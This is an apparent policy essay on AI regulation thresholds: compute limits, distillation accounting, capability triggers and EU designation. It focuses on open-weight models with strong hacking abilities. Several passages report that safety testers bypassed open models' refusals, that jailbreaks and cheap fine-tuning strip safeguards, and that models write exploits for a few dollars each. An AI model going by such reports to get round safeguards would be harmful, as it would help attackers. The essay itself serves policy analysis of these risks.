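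Refusals offer little protection. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests, even with a jailbreak, but it refused none of ten exploit-writing tasks that had no obviously criminal purpose. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the safety nonprofit SaferAI found no refusals on its hacking and biology tasks. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI and the Japanese institute independently confirmed the model's underlying ability. All these tests understate the problem, because someone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals altogether.

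### Biology

There is much less evidence on biological weapons. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models, though less often than other Chinese models. But CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. GLM-5.2 came within two points of Mythos Preview on a test of graduate-level science, which suggests that it can answer many advanced biology questions correctly, but making a pathogen also takes practical skill.

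UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best models outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment has failed. It estimated that open models trail the best models by four to eight months. If that lag applies to biology, open models now have some of these abilities.

AI advice that seems sound in writing may still not help a beginner in the laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this by randomly assigning 153 novices to do laboratory tasks resembling steps in producing a virus, with either AI models or the internet alone. Four of the 77 people in the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

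This result counts against the claim that mid-2025 models turned novices into capable virologists, but it does not rule out a smaller benefit. So few participants succeeded that the trial would have had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a benefit only if AI had more than tripled the completion rate, to about 22 per cent. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. In cell culture, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. In their pooled analysis, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

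The further a current model has advanced beyond those of mid-2025, the less informative the trial is about it. The result is still informative about DeepSeek V4, which is about level with GPT-5, a model released as the trial was ending. It is less informative about GLM-5.2, which CAISI compares to a model from December 2025, and even less so about anything newer. Better models may not change the result if clumsy technique, rather than a lack of advice, holds novices back, but only another trial would settle whether they do. Neither the existing trial nor a new one would provide much evidence about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills and could make better use of expert advice.

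#### Specialised models

Some biological models are cheap for a different reason: they learn from DNA or proteins and need no general knowledge. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues (2025), in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, describe a model with 40 billion parameters that they trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the usual rule:

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

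That is about a forty-fifth of the American threshold and would cost roughly $4.5 million at late November's chip prices. King, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, used models from the same family to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. These viruses cannot infect people, and the Evo 2 team left viruses of humans, animals and plants out of the training data as a precaution. Still, the work shows that a model far below every compute threshold can help design a working virus.

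Such models are tools for experts. They don't explain protocols to beginners, and someone still has to build and test what they design. But laws on general-purpose models, such as SB 53, don't cover them. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a separate reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. This threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general one, and Evo 2 would have exceeded it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

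### How much do these models add?

Critics of the alarm over Chinese models point out in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that skilled researchers can already find many of the same software flaws without AI. By a similar argument, each new release adds only the capability that existing models lack. If GLM-5.2 is already free to download, Kimi K3 adds only the eight points between them on ExploitBench. Defenders also benefit from these models. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argued that small security teams and the volunteers who maintain open-source software should have strong tools too, not only a few companies with access to closed models.

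However, comparing each model only with the last one hides the total increase in capability. Three releases between June and August 2026 raised the best open-weight score on ExploitBench from about 21 per cent to more than 50. If the same increase had come in smaller steps, each model could have looked only modestly better than the one before. A fairer baseline would be what attackers could do before any of these models existed.

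The comparison with skilled researchers also leaves out cost. GLM-5.3 worked through all 41 flaws in the Japanese test for $679, or about $17 each. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a full attempt on its simulated network at about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Experts who can do this work are scarce and mostly law-abiding. An attacker, who needs only one success, can now make hundreds of attempts for a few thousand dollars.

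One possible example of real harm is the breach of several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October. The attacker used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model, according to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). Even if those reports are right, they do not show that the attack would have failed with older tools. There is now good evidence of added risk in hacking, though nobody has measured its size. Added risk in biology remains plausible but unproven.

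### The lag argument

Defenders of size-based exemptions can accept that uncovered models will become dangerous and still favour them, as long as cheap models stay far enough behind the frontier. The largest developers then develop each new dangerous capability first, and can warn the authorities and limit access while everyone else prepares.

This is roughly what happened with automated hacking in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help. Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. GLM-5.3 arrived with similar abilities about four months later. Without the delay, attackers could have used such a model before the people responsible for fixing those flaws knew about any of them.

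Four months is not long, though, because after someone finds a flaw, the software's maintainers have to write a fix and users have to install it. Hospitals or factories may run old software for years. The Firefox experiment shows that a published fix can help attackers until users get the update. In October, a wave of critical vulnerabilities came to light, which some called "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, saw it as when AI's cyber risks started to materialise, but took the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working.

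Estimates of the lag vary. The British institute found that open-weight models trailed by six to ten months on hacking for most of 2025, and by four to seven months in mid-2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a slightly longer figure for GLM-5.3, so the gap may not be shrinking steadily. On general ability, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind in early December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The House committee concluded that a safe six-month lead no longer exists in cybersecurity. That is right about writing exploits, but Barry's broader index still shows a lead of about six months.

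A developer can also close the gap in one dangerous skill by training for it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments. The model then scored 84.5 per cent on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5. An average lag across many tasks therefore does not guarantee advance warning of a particular dangerous skill.

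The lag argument holds only if the first dangerous model is a covered one. Mythos Preview may well have been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but some of Anthropic's other frontier models were not. Anthropic also chose to restrict Mythos Preview without any law requiring it, and SB 53 would have allowed a general release as long as the company followed its own published framework. The argument fails altogether for specialised biology models, because no larger, supervised model has to come first and a university laboratory could be the first to reach a dangerous ability.

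Defences against the dangers of an open-weight model must be ready by its release date. If a closed model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, its developer can add safeguards, ban users or withdraw it. UK AISI points out that an open-weight developer permanently loses those options on release. The best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and Barnett argues that nobody could reliably verify that every copy had been deleted. A delay of several months helps a lot against hacking, where a software fix can take days. The same delay would give much less protection against a biological danger, because new vaccines and better monitoring for disease outbreaks take much longer.

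### What the duties would change

Suppose a small American company trains a strong open-weight model for $15 million, and California applies the full duties of SB 53 to the company. These would have some value, because a startup that had never thought about biological weapons would have to think about them before release, and outsiders could criticise weak tests. But SB 53 does not forbid releasing a dangerous model. If the company's own safety framework allowed it, the company could find that its model writes working exploits, report this accurately and publish the weights the same day.

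Incident reporting would help even less. A company can watch for misuse of a model on its own servers, but it cannot see what people do with a copy on their own machines. Most of California's reporting duties apply only after someone is injured or killed, which is too late for open weights. Even OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, which involved closed models, fell outside those duties.

#### Foreign developers

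Two Chinese developers have already taken steps like those a safety framework might contain, though no American law required them to. One of them, Z.ai, delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks for safety work and gave selected security partners early access. It also trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests, but anyone who downloads the released weights can leave the screening out. Z.ai followed a process that looked careful and still gave everyone a powerful hacking tool, so requiring such a process might not have changed the outcome.

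Moonshot removed hacking-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro while keeping general programming skills, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The company did this before publishing the weights, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) also reports. Removing the data should last longer than training the model to refuse, because a user can't unlock a skill the model never learned. But someone with suitable data and enough chips could train the skill back in, and a model that programs well already has some of the skills hacking requires. The precaution could still make a released model safer, and none of the state laws requires it.

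American states would struggle to enforce such a requirement against Moonshot. SB 53 does not exempt foreign companies, and California's attorney general could sue one and might collect a fine if it had money or customers in the United States. But a Chinese court is unlikely to collect the fine on California's behalf. The maximum fine of $1 million would also mean little to Z.ai, which had a market value of about $65 billion in July. Z.ai's revenue was $105 million in 2025, well below California's $500 million threshold. If its revenue keeps doubling every year, as it has since 2022, it will pass the threshold in 2028.

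A state has more power over American companies that host or use Chinese models. The House committee's investigation covered Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. A law could require such companies to test a model before adopting it or to disclose where it came from. That might protect their customers from a model with hidden faults, but it would not stop a criminal who downloads the same model from a server abroad.

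China's government can reach these developers more easily. In October it proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that find vulnerabilities. The rules are still a draft, and their final wording will determine whether they apply to a general-purpose model with strong hacking skills. If they do, they could limit the next GLM model more effectively than any American threshold.

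The best evidence that uncovered models are dangerous therefore comes from the developers American law can influence least. Extending SB 53 to small companies would mostly add paperwork for American startups, few of which build anything comparable to GLM-5.3. That could change as training gets cheaper. For now, the second half of the fourth premise is much weaker than the first.

#### People who modify open weights

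People who strip a model's safeguards for dangerous purposes would ignore a law requiring them to publish a safety framework. The House committee estimates that removing the safeguards from Z.ai's model takes a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. A cost or compute threshold low enough to cover this work would also cover many students and hobbyists, and honest modifiers would have to spend money to comply. Enforcement would be difficult too, because people can rename a modified model and build it into other products without saying where it came from.

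Governments can still punish people who use such a model for crime and make crime harder, for example by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. A law meant to prevent the modification would have to regulate the original developer before anyone downloads the model. New York's original RAISE Act came close to doing this by banning unreasonably risky deployments, but the state has since dropped the ban, which would not have applied to small developers anyway.

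## Adjusting the compute threshold

The simplest way to cover more models is to lower the threshold. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposes a federal law for developers of models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, which is Europe's threshold and a tenth of California's. Developers would have duties only if they also earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

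This wording avoids some problems with existing definitions. Meeting either figure is enough to be covered, so a laboratory that spends $3 billion a year and sells nothing would have the full duties, which it would escape under the FRONTIER Act. Only revenue from AI counts, so a supermarket chain could train a modest language model without becoming a frontier developer. DeepSeek's status would probably no longer depend on High-Flyer's profits, although a hedge fund that trades with machine learning might have to argue about what "AI-derived" means.

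The proposal would mainly affect large American companies. It would cover Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and any of Anthropic's own 2026 models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. California's law covers none of these models. The proposal would not cover DeepSeek-V3, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B or Z.ai's GLM-5, which were each trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Z.ai also falls below the thresholds for both revenue and research spending.

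Anthropic says it based the scope on its current understanding of how much training a potentially dangerous model needs. It adds that this amount may fall over time and a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. The proposed revenue threshold is already five times the figure of about $100 million that Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* suggested in 2025.

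### Would it sweep in startups?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, objected in October 2026, when a draft bill based on the framework was circulating in Congress. He wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he added that 10^25 FLOP is about a hundredth of the compute used to train leading models, and that the costs would hurt smaller firms most (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

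Sacks's comparison with leading models holds only for the very largest training runs. Four days after Sacks made it, Kaplan disclosed that some of Anthropic's frontier models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, so a threshold of 10^25 FLOP is within a factor of ten of the compute used for those models.

Whether the threshold would "eventually" reach most startups depends on the price of computing. Better algorithms make a 10^25 FLOP model more capable without making the 10^25 operations cheaper. Over the long run, the price of computing has roughly halved every two to three years. If it halves every two and a half years, a training run that costs $20 million today will cost $10 million in mid-2029, $5 million at the end of 2031 and $1.25 million at the end of 2036. Many startups could afford that, so judging only by the price of computing, Sacks is right, though it would take about a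 decade.

Over the past year, computing prices rose instead. The same run would have cost about $12 million at October 2025 rental prices. The true increase may be smaller than the difference between the two figures, because they are based on different kinds of contract, but computing certainly did not get cheaper.

Anthropic's framework already contained an answer to Sacks. A startup that trains a 10^25 FLOP model for $1.25 million in 2036 will still have no duties unless it earns $500 million from AI or spends $1 billion on research. Cheaper chips don't weaken that protection. The framework adjusts the revenue threshold for inflation but includes no such adjustment for the spending threshold.

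The condition would stop protecting startups that become very successful. Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, said in November 2025 that its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion. In March 2026 a Cursor executive, Lee Robinson, said that about a quarter of the compute used for its Composer 2 model went into the base model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and the rest into Cursor's own training. Kimi K2.5 took roughly 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the total for Composer 2 would be about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Anysphere would be a covered developer under Anthropic's framework, and it could easily afford a safety team.

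#### The draft bill is different

The bill that Sacks was criticising protects small companies less well than the framework does. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft, last edited on 29 September, with two tiers of developer. The draft defines a frontier developer as anyone in interstate or foreign commerce who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. The $500 million revenue test does not apply to this lower tier.

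Rijo could not confirm who wrote the draft, which never mentions Anthropic. But *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, describing the draft as a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language. The draft departs from the framework, which places no duties on a developer below the size condition. Under the draft, a startup with a $20 million training run is a frontier developer, and the revenue test can exempt it only from the heavier duties.

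How much this would matter depends on the lower tier's duties. If they resemble California's, the startup would have the small burden of publishing a short transparency report and reporting serious incidents. Still, Sacks's objection is stronger against the bill than against the framework, and the reply about company size is correct only for the framework.

The draft may also be harder to correct later. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls it "remarkably rigid" because the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. His criticism is about safety standards, not the compute threshold. But a fixed threshold with no size condition in the lower tier would cover more startups every time computing got cheaper, and only Congress could change that.

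Anthropic has promised to revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Cimino responded to four criticisms, none of which concerned the compute threshold. They were about how far the bill overrides state law, how difficult it makes blocking a model, how much harm counts as catastrophic and how the rules would be updated.

Congress could fix the lower tier by adding a size condition to it. A mid-2026 draft of the Great American AI Act did this with a revenue threshold for frontier developers. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the state laws lack such a threshold. But a small company with a very large model would then have no duties. There is no clear example of such a company at 10^26 FLOP, but there could soon be several at 10^25.

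### Counting compute from earlier models

Much of a cheap model's ability comes from compute that somebody else paid for, either to train the base model it started from or to train the teacher model whose outputs it was trained on. A law that counted this inherited compute could cover cheap models without lowering the threshold.

SB 53 counts some of the compute used to train earlier models. Its total includes the original training run and, in the text published by the California Department of Technology, any "material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If a developer fine-tunes a base model, the base model's compute counts towards the new model's total. The compute used to train a teacher model almost certainly does not count, because the student learns from the teacher's answers without taking any of its parameters and so is not a modified version of it.

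New York's original RAISE Act classified a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. The act defined distillation broadly, as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar capabilities.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

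The broadest approach would add the teacher model's compute to the student model's. This would close the "distillation loophole" that Casper and colleagues describe in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*.

Suppose a startup downloads an open-weight model with 40 billion active parameters, which another company trained on 25 trillion tokens. The startup then buys 50 billion tokens of worked answers from a closed model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and fine-tunes the downloaded model for one pass over those answers.

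base model: 6 × (40 × 10^9) × (25 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

fine-tuning: 6 × (40 × 10^9) × (50 × 10^9) = 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP

The fine-tuning takes about 8,300 chip-hours and costs about $25,000, plus whatever the closed model's owner charges for the answers.

| Rule | What it measures | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Base plus fine-tuning | 6.01 × 10^24 FLOP | Not a frontier model |
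| RAISE Act as first passed | Cost of the distillation run | $25,000 | Not a frontier model |
| EU guideline | Fine-tuning as a share of the base | 0.2 per cent | Startup is not the provider |
| Counting the teacher | Base, fine-tuning and teacher | 2.06 × 10^26 FLOP | Above every threshold |

Only the last rule makes any difference, and the teacher accounts for 97 per cent of its total.

New York's $5 million minimum was too high to cover this kind of distillation. To spend that much on fine-tuning, the startup would need about 10 trillion tokens of answers, 200 times as many as in the example and more than 2,000 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1. The clause could apply to a student trained from scratch, such as one trained with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a fortieth of the normal threshold. But the developer also had to have spent more than $100 million on training frontier models, so in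 practice the clause covered only smaller models from the largest developers. Covering those models would have been useful, because their exclusion is the biggest gap in the current state laws. New York dropped the clause when it adopted California's definitions.

#### Whose teacher?

Adding every teacher's compute would cause three problems. The startup can't know how much compute a closed teacher used, since even Anthropic's disclosure gave no figures for individual models. The startup also may not know which models were its teachers. DeepSeek-V3's training data contained web pages with many answers from OpenAI's models, and any developer that trains on recent web text will have the same problem. Finally, the total would overstate how much the student learned. The smallest student of R1 scored only about a third as high as R1 on hard mathematics, but this rule would count all of R1's compute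 toward the student's total.

A narrower rule would count the teacher model's training compute only if the same company, or an affiliate, trained both models. The company would know how much compute it had used, and startups that buy answers from another company's model would be unaffected. Anthropic has not disclosed whether it used Mythos or Fable to teach its smaller Claude models. If it did, the smaller models could become frontier models under California law without any change to the threshold. The rule would still not cover Chinese developers that distil American models, but American law has little power over them anyway.

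### When a download creates a frontier developer

Counting inherited compute could also cover companies that don't develop frontier models. A hospital group with $2 billion in revenue might download a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and fine-tune it to summarise patient notes. The fine-tuning would take 10^20 FLOP, or about 70 chip-hours, and cost about $200. Under a rule that counted only cumulative compute, the hospital group would be treated as having trained a frontier model. The revenue test, which legislators meant as a protection, would then make it a *large* frontier developer, and it would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

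California avoids this result by requiring that the developer itself has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 FLOP on the model. The leaked federal draft also counts the original training run and later fine-tuning, but Rijo's account of its definition of a frontier developer includes no such requirement. If the final text also lacked one, a company that fine-tuned Llama 3.1-405B, which took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, might count as a frontier developer.

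Combining the lower threshold with inherited compute makes both problems worse. Few open-weight models are likely to exceed 10^26 FLOP, but some already exceed 10^25, and companies of every kind adapt them. Sacks's prediction about Silicon Valley could then come true immediately, even if chip prices don't fall. Congress could prevent this by copying one clause from California.

A draft statute by Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies instead of models, makes anyone who fine-tunes an existing model the developer of the new version. This is a sensible way to assign responsibility for a change, such as removing a model's safeguards. But fine-tuning a model should not trigger heavy duties unless the developer also meets another test, such as the $1 billion in research spending that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested.

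The EU's ratio easily exempts the hospital group, whose fine-tuning adds less than a millionth of the original compute. It still covers serious modifications such as Cursor's, which by Robinson's figures took about three times the compute used to train the base model, or nine times the EU limit.

But under this ratio, the larger the original model, the more compute someone can add without becoming the provider. For a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, the limit is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which costs about $100 million and is five times the amount at which the EU presumes that a new model poses systemic risk. If the modifier does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it, the guidelines instead set the limit at a third of the 10^25 threshold, which is one-fifteenth of the limit in this example.

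A modification that uses little compute can also change a model substantially. DeepSeek needed only about 5 per cent of V3's training time to turn it into R1. If another company had done the same work, it would not have become the model's provider under the guidelines. To cover that company, the threshold would have to be about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or roughly $400,000 of computing. Many ordinary businesses could spend that much adapting a model, and regulators could not tell from the compute total whether the result was a new reasoning model or a better customer-service assistant.

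### Should the threshold rise or fall?

Any compute threshold a legislature sets will soon be out of date. Whether it should then be raised or lowered depends on its purpose.

One purpose is to cover every model above a fixed level of danger. As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach that level, so the threshold has to fall:

threshold after *t* years = starting threshold ÷ (annual efficiency gain)^*t*

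The other purpose of a threshold is to cover only the most advanced models. The threshold then has to rise with the compute used in the largest training runs, which grew about four- or fivefold each year for most of the past decade. In the table, both kinds of threshold start at 10^26 FLOP, and the compute used in the largest runs is assumed to grow fourfold each year.

| Start of year | Fixed danger, 2.5-fold gain | Fixed danger, 6-fold gain | Following the frontier |
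|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 2028 | 4 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^26 |
| 2029 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| 2030 | 6.4 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 6.4 × 10^27 |
| Cost of a run at the 2030 threshold, at November 2026 prices | $13 million | $950,000 | $13 billion |

After three years, the sixfold version of the fixed-danger threshold is about 14,000 times lower than the threshold that follows the frontier. The lower threshold covers well-funded startups and many university laboratories, while the higher one covers perhaps a handful of companies.

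Transformer argued for a rising threshold in 2024. It proposed setting the threshold just above existing models, testing every model that exceeded it and, if none proved dangerous, raising it before the next generation arrived. The aim was to notice dangerous abilities when they first appeared, without burdening startups. Transformer left open what should happen to the threshold in the long term, once such abilities spread to smaller models.

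Transformer's method allows the threshold to rise only while the newest models prove harmless. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview could build sophisticated exploits, and by August an open-weight model from Z.ai had matched it in that skill. The condition for raising the threshold therefore no longer holds, at least for hacking.

An early version of SB 1047 took the opposite approach. According to *Thoughts on SB 1047*, it also covered models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP if their developers expected them to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with more than that. The threshold would thus have adjusted to better algorithms without anyone measuring the rate of progress. It would also soon have covered startups. At the sixfold rate, a developer could match that 2024 model two years later with about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than was used to train DeepSeek-V3, which cost about $6 million.

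Anthropic's proposal has the same problem. If 10^25 FLOP was the right threshold for potentially dangerous models in June 2026, the sixfold rate implies that 3.3 × 10^24, the compute used to train V3, will be enough to train such models by early 2027. An annual review could barely keep up. The size condition limits the harm to startups from a lower threshold, but it also means that lowering the threshold again would cover additional models only from large companies.

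#### Why a formula won't do

A legislature could write an annual reduction in the threshold into the law, which would at least give developers notice. But estimates of how much more efficient training becomes each year range from about 2.5-fold to 60-fold. After three years, a formula based on the lowest estimate would put the threshold at 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP, while one based on the highest would put it below 10^21 FLOP, low enough to cover student projects.

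The danger from a given ability also changes. Once companies have fixed the flaws that Mythos Preview can find, another model that finds the same flaws adds much less risk. If suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders better, a model needs more biological skill to pose the same risk. The right threshold for hacking may therefore fall more slowly than the compute needed to train a capable model. Biological defences take years to build, so the threshold for biology may have to fall almost as fast as that compute, and a single compute figure cannot do both.

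Someone therefore has to judge the evidence regularly, and laws and proposals differ on who should. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission amend the 10^25 FLOP threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. Anthropic's framework has an agency review the threshold each year, with safeguards against too much discretion. The FRONTIER Act would let an official raise its thresholds but never lower them, so they could not track a fixed level of danger as training becomes more efficient. SB 53 leaves every change to the legislature.

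### California's review

California's Department of Technology must send the legislature its first recommendations on SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists further reports due every January, with no end date.

The statute requires the department to recommend a definition of "frontier model" that applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". If the largest training runs keep growing, this requirement points towards a higher threshold, even if models below it become more dangerous. For now, it could justify a lower threshold, because the current definition misses some of Anthropic's frontier models.

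The department also has to consider whether a developer can tell before training or deployment if the law will apply to it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the answer.

Simply lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP would keep the test to one number. Developers could still estimate their compute before renting any chips, because they choose the number of parameters and tokens in advance. It is harder for outsiders to check a developer's compute. Anyone can estimate the compute behind an open-weight model whose developer reports its training data, but even careful estimates for closed models can be wrong by a factor of two or more. Lowering the threshold would not make those estimates less accurate, but it would change which models are close enough to the threshold for the error to matter.

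Counting a company's own teacher models toward the threshold works less well. The company would usually know in advance that it planned to use one, but the law would have to define distillation. Inspectors or auditors would also have to check where a closed model's training data came from, because outsiders can't see this.

A threshold that changes every year is simple and easy to look up, but it makes early decisions difficult because a developer might begin a training run in November, when the model is exempt, and finish in February, when it no longer is. The law could solve this by applying the threshold in force on the day training began. New York's original act similarly priced computing as of that date.

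California's statute directs the department to adopt any federal definition consistent with the statute's purposes, so if Congress enacts a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, California will have little reason to recommend anything else. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Representative Trahan released an updated FRONTIER Act in November with "a federal floor on AI legislation". If that floor lets states set stricter rules, California could keep a lower threshold even after Congress acts.

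The department's public consultation also closed before the break-in at Hugging Face, the release of GLM-5.3 and Kaplan's disclosure about Claude. The department promised to review only comments that arrived before 1 June 2026. The statute requires it to assess recent evidence, so it can still consider these events, but nobody could comment on them by the deadline.

#### The November recommendations

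The recommendations that California Governor Newsom published in November came from a separate review by the state's Government Operations Agency, which consulted four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. Besides the baseline standards, independent testing and shutdown powers, he announced a proposed power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

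None of the main recommendations in the announcement changes the 10^26 threshold or the revenue test. The proposed cap depends on how a company uses its models, so it could apply to a laboratory whose models are all below the threshold. If the standards for "all AI companies" are meant only for developers of powerful models, the legislature will need to define those models, and the department's report is the obvious source for a definition.

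Ziosi and colleagues, whose report is meant to guide how California applies SB 53, see the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape the state's approach for years. They view the law mainly as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for future policy, which is a good reason to lower the compute threshold for large companies. A developer that already has a safety team can report on a few more models at modest cost, and without those reports the state learns little about some of the most capable models in use.

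It is a weaker argument for extending the same duties to small companies, a question that SB 53's findings leave to possible later legislation.

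## Triggers based on what a model can do

Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP would still exempt most of the cheaply trained models that worry critics. A capability trigger would instead apply a law's duties when a model shows specified abilities, whatever it cost to train.

Naming an ability is not enough. "Can write working exploits" is too vague for a statute, because almost any model can exploit some flaw if the flaw is easy and the tester is patient. The law also has to fix the test, the conditions of testing, the score that counts as crossing and who decides:

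a model is covered if score(model, test, conditions) ≥ line

A compute threshold has a similar form, but people who properly count the compute used in the same training run should get the same total, whereas tests of the same model's capabilities may give different results depending on who runs them.

### Who measures, and when

The cheapest capability trigger is a score on general benchmarks. A developer, regulator or research group gives the finished model a fixed set of questions and tasks and combines the results into one score. The model meets the trigger when it reaches a score written in the law or the score of a named reference model. The score measures general ability, so it gives little direct evidence of danger.

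A dangerous-capability evaluation tests the harmful skill itself. Developers usually run these evaluations between training and release, sometimes with help from a government institute. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a simulated biological attack in which novices attempt the main steps with or without a model, and testers measure how much the model raises their success rate. A model crosses the threshold when it reaches an ability specified in advance, such as enabling people with basic technical training to make and use a biological weapon. Developers currently set most of these thresholds themselves, and a statute would need to define its own.

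The third option is designation, in which a regulator decides case by case whether a model crosses the threshold, within criteria that a court can review. The regulator can weigh test results together with other facts, such as how many people use the model. It can act at any time but will usually do so after release, when it has something to examine.

### Designation in the European Union

The EU can already classify a model as a systemic risk based on what it can do. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of independent scientists. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to meet the first condition, but a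 model can meet either condition with less compute.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains that high-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The standard therefore rises as the most advanced models improve. A model that matched Claude Mythos Preview in 2028 might not qualify, even if it could do as much damage as Mythos Preview could in 2026. The same paper argues that the model must also pose "systemic risk" as the Act separately defines it, which requires a significant effect on the EU market through wide reach or serious harm. If that reading is right, the Commission must prove both high-impact capabilities and systemic risk, and a startup with few users could dispute the second.

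*Annex XIII* of the Act lists what the Commission must consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or the estimated cost, time or energy of training
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
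- the number of registered end-users

The annex gives no weights for its criteria and no passing score. This lets the Commission cover a model like DeepSeek-R1, which took little compute to train but scored well and attracted many users. It also means a developer can't work out in advance whether the Commission will designate its model.

A provider can contest its status in two ways under Article 52, which Prighter's *Chapter 5* reproduces. If its model passes the compute threshold, it must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue at the same time that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the Commission has designated the model, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, giving detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. That is a long wait in this industry, since Z.ai replaced GLM-5.2 after two months. The provider can also go to the EU's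 courts.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) applies the annex to ESM3, a protein-design model that took about 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the threshold. It argues that the Commission could designate ESM3 because the annex names biological sequences and researchers regard the model as state of the art. But only a general-purpose model can be designated, and ESM3 may not qualify as one because it generates proteins, while the Commission's July 2025 guidelines use that label mainly for models that generate language, or images or video from text.

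#### Has the Commission used it?

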